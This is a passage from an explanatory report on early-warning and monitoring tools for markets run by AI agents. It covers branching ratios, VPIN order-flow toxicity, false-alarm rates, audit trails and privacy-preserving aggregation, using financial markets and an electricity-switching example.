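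This evidence comes from one crash and one comparison. The ratio also counted as "unusually high" whenever it was above the level it stayed under 95% of the time. With a new estimate every five minutes, or about 81 per trading day, roughly four would exceed that level on an average day.

Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud (2013), in *Critical reflexivity in financial markets*, disputed the long-term rise in the ratio. Filimonov and Sornette had assumed that the effect of each event fades quickly. Hardiman and colleagues let it fade slowly, fitted two months of data at a time, and found a ratio close to 1 in every period from 1998 to 2011. When they applied the earlier method to artificial data with a true ratio of 1, it gave a ratio below 1 that rose over the years, much like the published result. They attributed this rise to traders reacting faster, so that more reactions fell inside a 30-minute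 window. They agreed that short-term reactions had increased, and reserved judgement on whether the ratio could warn of a crash.

Filimonov and Sornette replied in *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model* (2013) that an estimated ratio near 1 can also be wrong. When they fitted the model to independent events whose frequency changed from time to time, the estimate was near 1 although the true ratio was 0.

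A simple formula makes both problems visible. Hardiman and Bouchaud (2014), in *Branching ratio approximation for the self-exciting Hawkes process*, showed that

*n* ≈ 1 − √(mean / variance),

where the mean and variance are those of the number of events in windows of equal length. If households switch independently at a steady average of 100 an hour, the variance is also 100 and the ratio is 0. Now suppose they still switch independently, but at an average of 50 in quiet hours and 150 in busy ones. The mean is still 100, but the variance is 2,600, and the formula gives 0.80. The operator would conclude that four-fifths of switches were reactions when none were. It has to remove the daily rhythm first.

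The estimate also depends on the length of the window. In Hardiman and Bouchaud's data for 2010, it rose towards 1 as the windows grew longer. When they halved the window every 18 months to match the increasing speed of trading, the estimate no longer rose over the years.

Herrera-Marín (2026) proved in *Minimax and adaptive inference for branching ratios under long memory* that a limited record can't fully separate slow reactions from outside events, because both leave almost the same trace. Halving the error of an ordinary average takes four times as much data, but halving the error of an estimated branching ratio can take 16 times as much or more when reactions fade slowly.

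The ratio is therefore a poor measure of how close a market is to instability. It may be more useful for detecting changes. The operator can keep the window fixed, compare each reading with those from the same hour on ordinary days, and investigate a jump. If reactions speed up over the years, the operator will have to update what it counts as ordinary.

### Order-flow toxicity

Another indicator looks at whether trading is one-sided. A firm that stands ready to buy and sell loses money when its counterparts know something it doesn't, and traders call such orders toxic. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2012), in *Flow Toxicity and Liquidity in a High-frequency World*, proposed a measure called VPIN, the volume-synchronised probability of informed trading. It divides trading into buckets of equal volume *V*, typically a fiftieth of an average day's volume, and averages the imbalance over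 the last *m* buckets, typically 50:

VPIN = Σ |buys − sells| / (*mV*).

If every bucket holds 1,000 contracts, VPIN is 0 when buyers and sellers each initiate 500, and 0.8 when buyers initiate 900 and sellers 100. Buckets fill faster in heavy trading, so VPIN updates faster when there is more activity to monitor.

Easley and co-authors reported that VPIN for the E-mini was abnormally high more than an hour before the 2010 crash. In *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, Andersen and Bondarenko (2014) found that VPIN peaked after the crash and that it predicted volatility mainly because it rose and fell with the amount of trading. Easley and co-authors disputed how Andersen and Bondarenko had calculated VPIN.

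Much of the disagreement is about how to tell buys from sells. VPIN's inventors inferred the split from price changes. In the basic version, if the price rises by twice its typical amount in a minute, the formula counts about 98% of that minute's volume as buying, whoever initiated the trades. A large price move therefore automatically produces a high VPIN. Andersen and Bondarenko found that the measure behaved very differently when they classified each trade accurately, which is strong evidence against treating it as an independent early warning.

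The electricity operator doesn't have this problem, since it knows which supplier each household leaves and joins. It could calculate each supplier's imbalance exactly. But a good offer should also produce one-sided switching, so the operator would need to compare the switching with the number of homes the supplier can still serve.

### False alarms

If real emergencies are rare, even an accurate alarm is usually wrong when it goes off. An alarm that checks for emergencies every hour runs 8,760 times a year. If it goes off wrongly 1% of the time, it gives about 88 false alarms a year. If there are two real emergencies a year and it catches 90% of them, it gives an average of 1.8 correct alarms. Only about one alarm in 50 is then real, and staff will soon stop checking them.

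A second signal can change this greatly if its errors differ from those of the first. The table assumes the second signal is as accurate as the first and that the operator acts only when both agree. The last column uses the earlier example, in which spreading a rush of 450,000 switches over 30 days costs households $2.1 million but saves the supplier $4 million. After a false alarm, the operator spreads an ordinary day's 60,000 switches, which costs households about $286,000.

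| Alarm | False alarms a year | Episodes caught | Alarms that are real | Gain or loss a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One signal | 88 | 1.8 | 2% | −$22 million |
| Two independent signals | 0.9 | 1.6 | 65% | +$2.8 million |
| Two signals, where the second repeats 20% of the first's false alarms | 18 | 1.6 | 8% | −$2 million |

The branching ratio and VPIN would probably be a poor pair, because both can rise just from busier trading. Either would pair better with a count of the homes each supplier can still serve.

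While the operator waits for a second signal, 450,000 households might switch. A graded response avoids this. The operator could hold all switches for one day after the first signal, at about $20,000 per false alarm, and spread them over 30 days only if a second signal confirms the first. The holds would cost about $2 million a year, leaving a gain of roughly $0.8 million. The operator can also check slow-moving quantities less often. A daily check with the same 1% error rate gives fewer than four false alarms a year, but it would be useless for a crash that is over in half an hour.

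The 90% detection rate is hard to verify. At two episodes a year, measuring it to within ten percentage points would take about 17 years. Reid and colleagues recommend feeding invented failures and replays of near misses into the stream that staff review. The operator could run dozens of these drills a year, including some in which two signals disagree.

### Reconstructing what happened

After an event, investigators need to put every participant's actions in order. Reid and colleagues warn of a broken attribution chain, in which each organisation has good logs of its own agents but nobody can combine them. They propose identities that link every agent to a principal, a shared log that reveals tampering, and a digital signature from each participant on its own records. A signature commits the participant to its account, so that it can't change it later without detection, but doesn't prove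 that the recorded action took place.

For each switch, the operator could record the time, the agent, the household's meter number, the model version, the tariff the agent had read and the rule that made it act. The clocks also have to be synchronized. If one supplier's clock runs two minutes slow, its price cut may appear to come before the rival's cut that prompted it.

The largest system of this kind is the American Consolidated Audit Trail, which tracks orders for shares and options from start to finish. After the 2010 flash crash, regulators took almost five months to publish their reconstruction of it. The SEC ordered the audit trail in 2012, but brokers did not begin reporting until 2020, and the last major part, which covers customers, was not complete until 2024. Its operators budgeted nearly $250 million to run it in 2025. That July, a federal appeals court threw out the SEC's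 plan for dividing the cost between exchanges and brokers.

The system is also too slow to serve as an alarm. Brokers report by the following morning, and regulators receive corrected data on the fifth day after the trade. Privacy has been another difficulty, and in February 2025 the SEC stopped requiring individuals' names, addresses and years of birth.

An electricity market would have tens of thousands of switches a day instead of billions of market events, so the computing would cost far less. The long delay is a more relevant warning than the cost. Reid and colleagues expect shared monitoring to be cheap to build while such markets are forming and expensive or impossible to add later.

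### Pooling measurements without pooling client data

Competitors may refuse to put their customers' records in a shared database, but many useful measurements need only totals. Suppose three developers' agents would move 120,000, 90,000 and 70,000 households away from a supplier if its credit rating fell. To keep its figure private, each developer changes it before sending it to the operator. The first adds a secret random number that the second subtracts, the second adds another that the third subtracts, and the third adds one that the first subtracts. The operator can't work out any developer's real figure from the number it receives, but the three numbers still add up to 280,000. This technique, called secure aggregation, could expose a shared exit rule before anything triggers it.

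Kohli shows that a total is also enough to calculate the effective number of agents. The method first rescales each client's daily trade to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. If *S* is the sum of the rescaled trades of *N* clients on a given day, the effective number is *N*² divided by the average of *S*² over many days. *S* stays small when the clients act independently, because most of their trades cancel, and becomes very large when they act together.

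A total can still reveal something about one client if an observer knows everyone else's trades. Differential privacy prevents this by adding just enough random noise to hide whether any one client is included. The noise doesn't need to grow with the number of clients, so it matters less in a large market. With 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting Kohli tried, the typical error in the effective number was 0.2%.

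Daily decisions are harder because the noise doesn't average out as it does over years. When Kohli used the noisy total to trigger a cap on trading, with the same 100,000 clients and the same setting, noise alone triggered the cap on an extra 23% of days. The cap reduced the market's worst falls by 24%, compared with 41% when it used exact figures. With a million clients, the difference disappeared. Those monitoring a smaller market could accept weaker privacy or add up several days at a time.

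Secure aggregation also hides false reports. If a developer reported 7,000 households instead of 70,000, the total would be distorted and the operator could not tell which figure was wrong. Occasional confidential audits of individual developers would make lying riskier.

### What financial authorities collect

Financial authorities mostly collect information on who uses AI and for what, rather than on how agents behave together. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators from the largest economies, reviewed their methods in *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (October 2025). Authorities relied largely on surveys, conversations with firms and public information. The Board said this work was at an early stage and pointed to inconsistent definitions and a lack of comparable data. It suggested several indicators,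 including ones for adoption and for dependence on outside providers.

The survey that the Bank of England and the FCA published in October 2026, for example, shows how much freedom firms give their agents. But a firm that answers "conditional autonomy" could be running one cautious agent or a thousand that all sell on the same signal. Kohli notes that supervisors already have transaction records but lack a measure of how far agents trade together across platforms.

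European trade reports come closer, because since 2018 investment firms have had to state in each report which person or algorithm made the decision to trade and which carried it out. Supervisors can therefore tell one firm's algorithms apart, but they can't see whether algorithms at 50 firms run on the same language model. Adding the model's name and version to the report would let them measure that directly, although the data would still arrive too late to stop a crash in progress.
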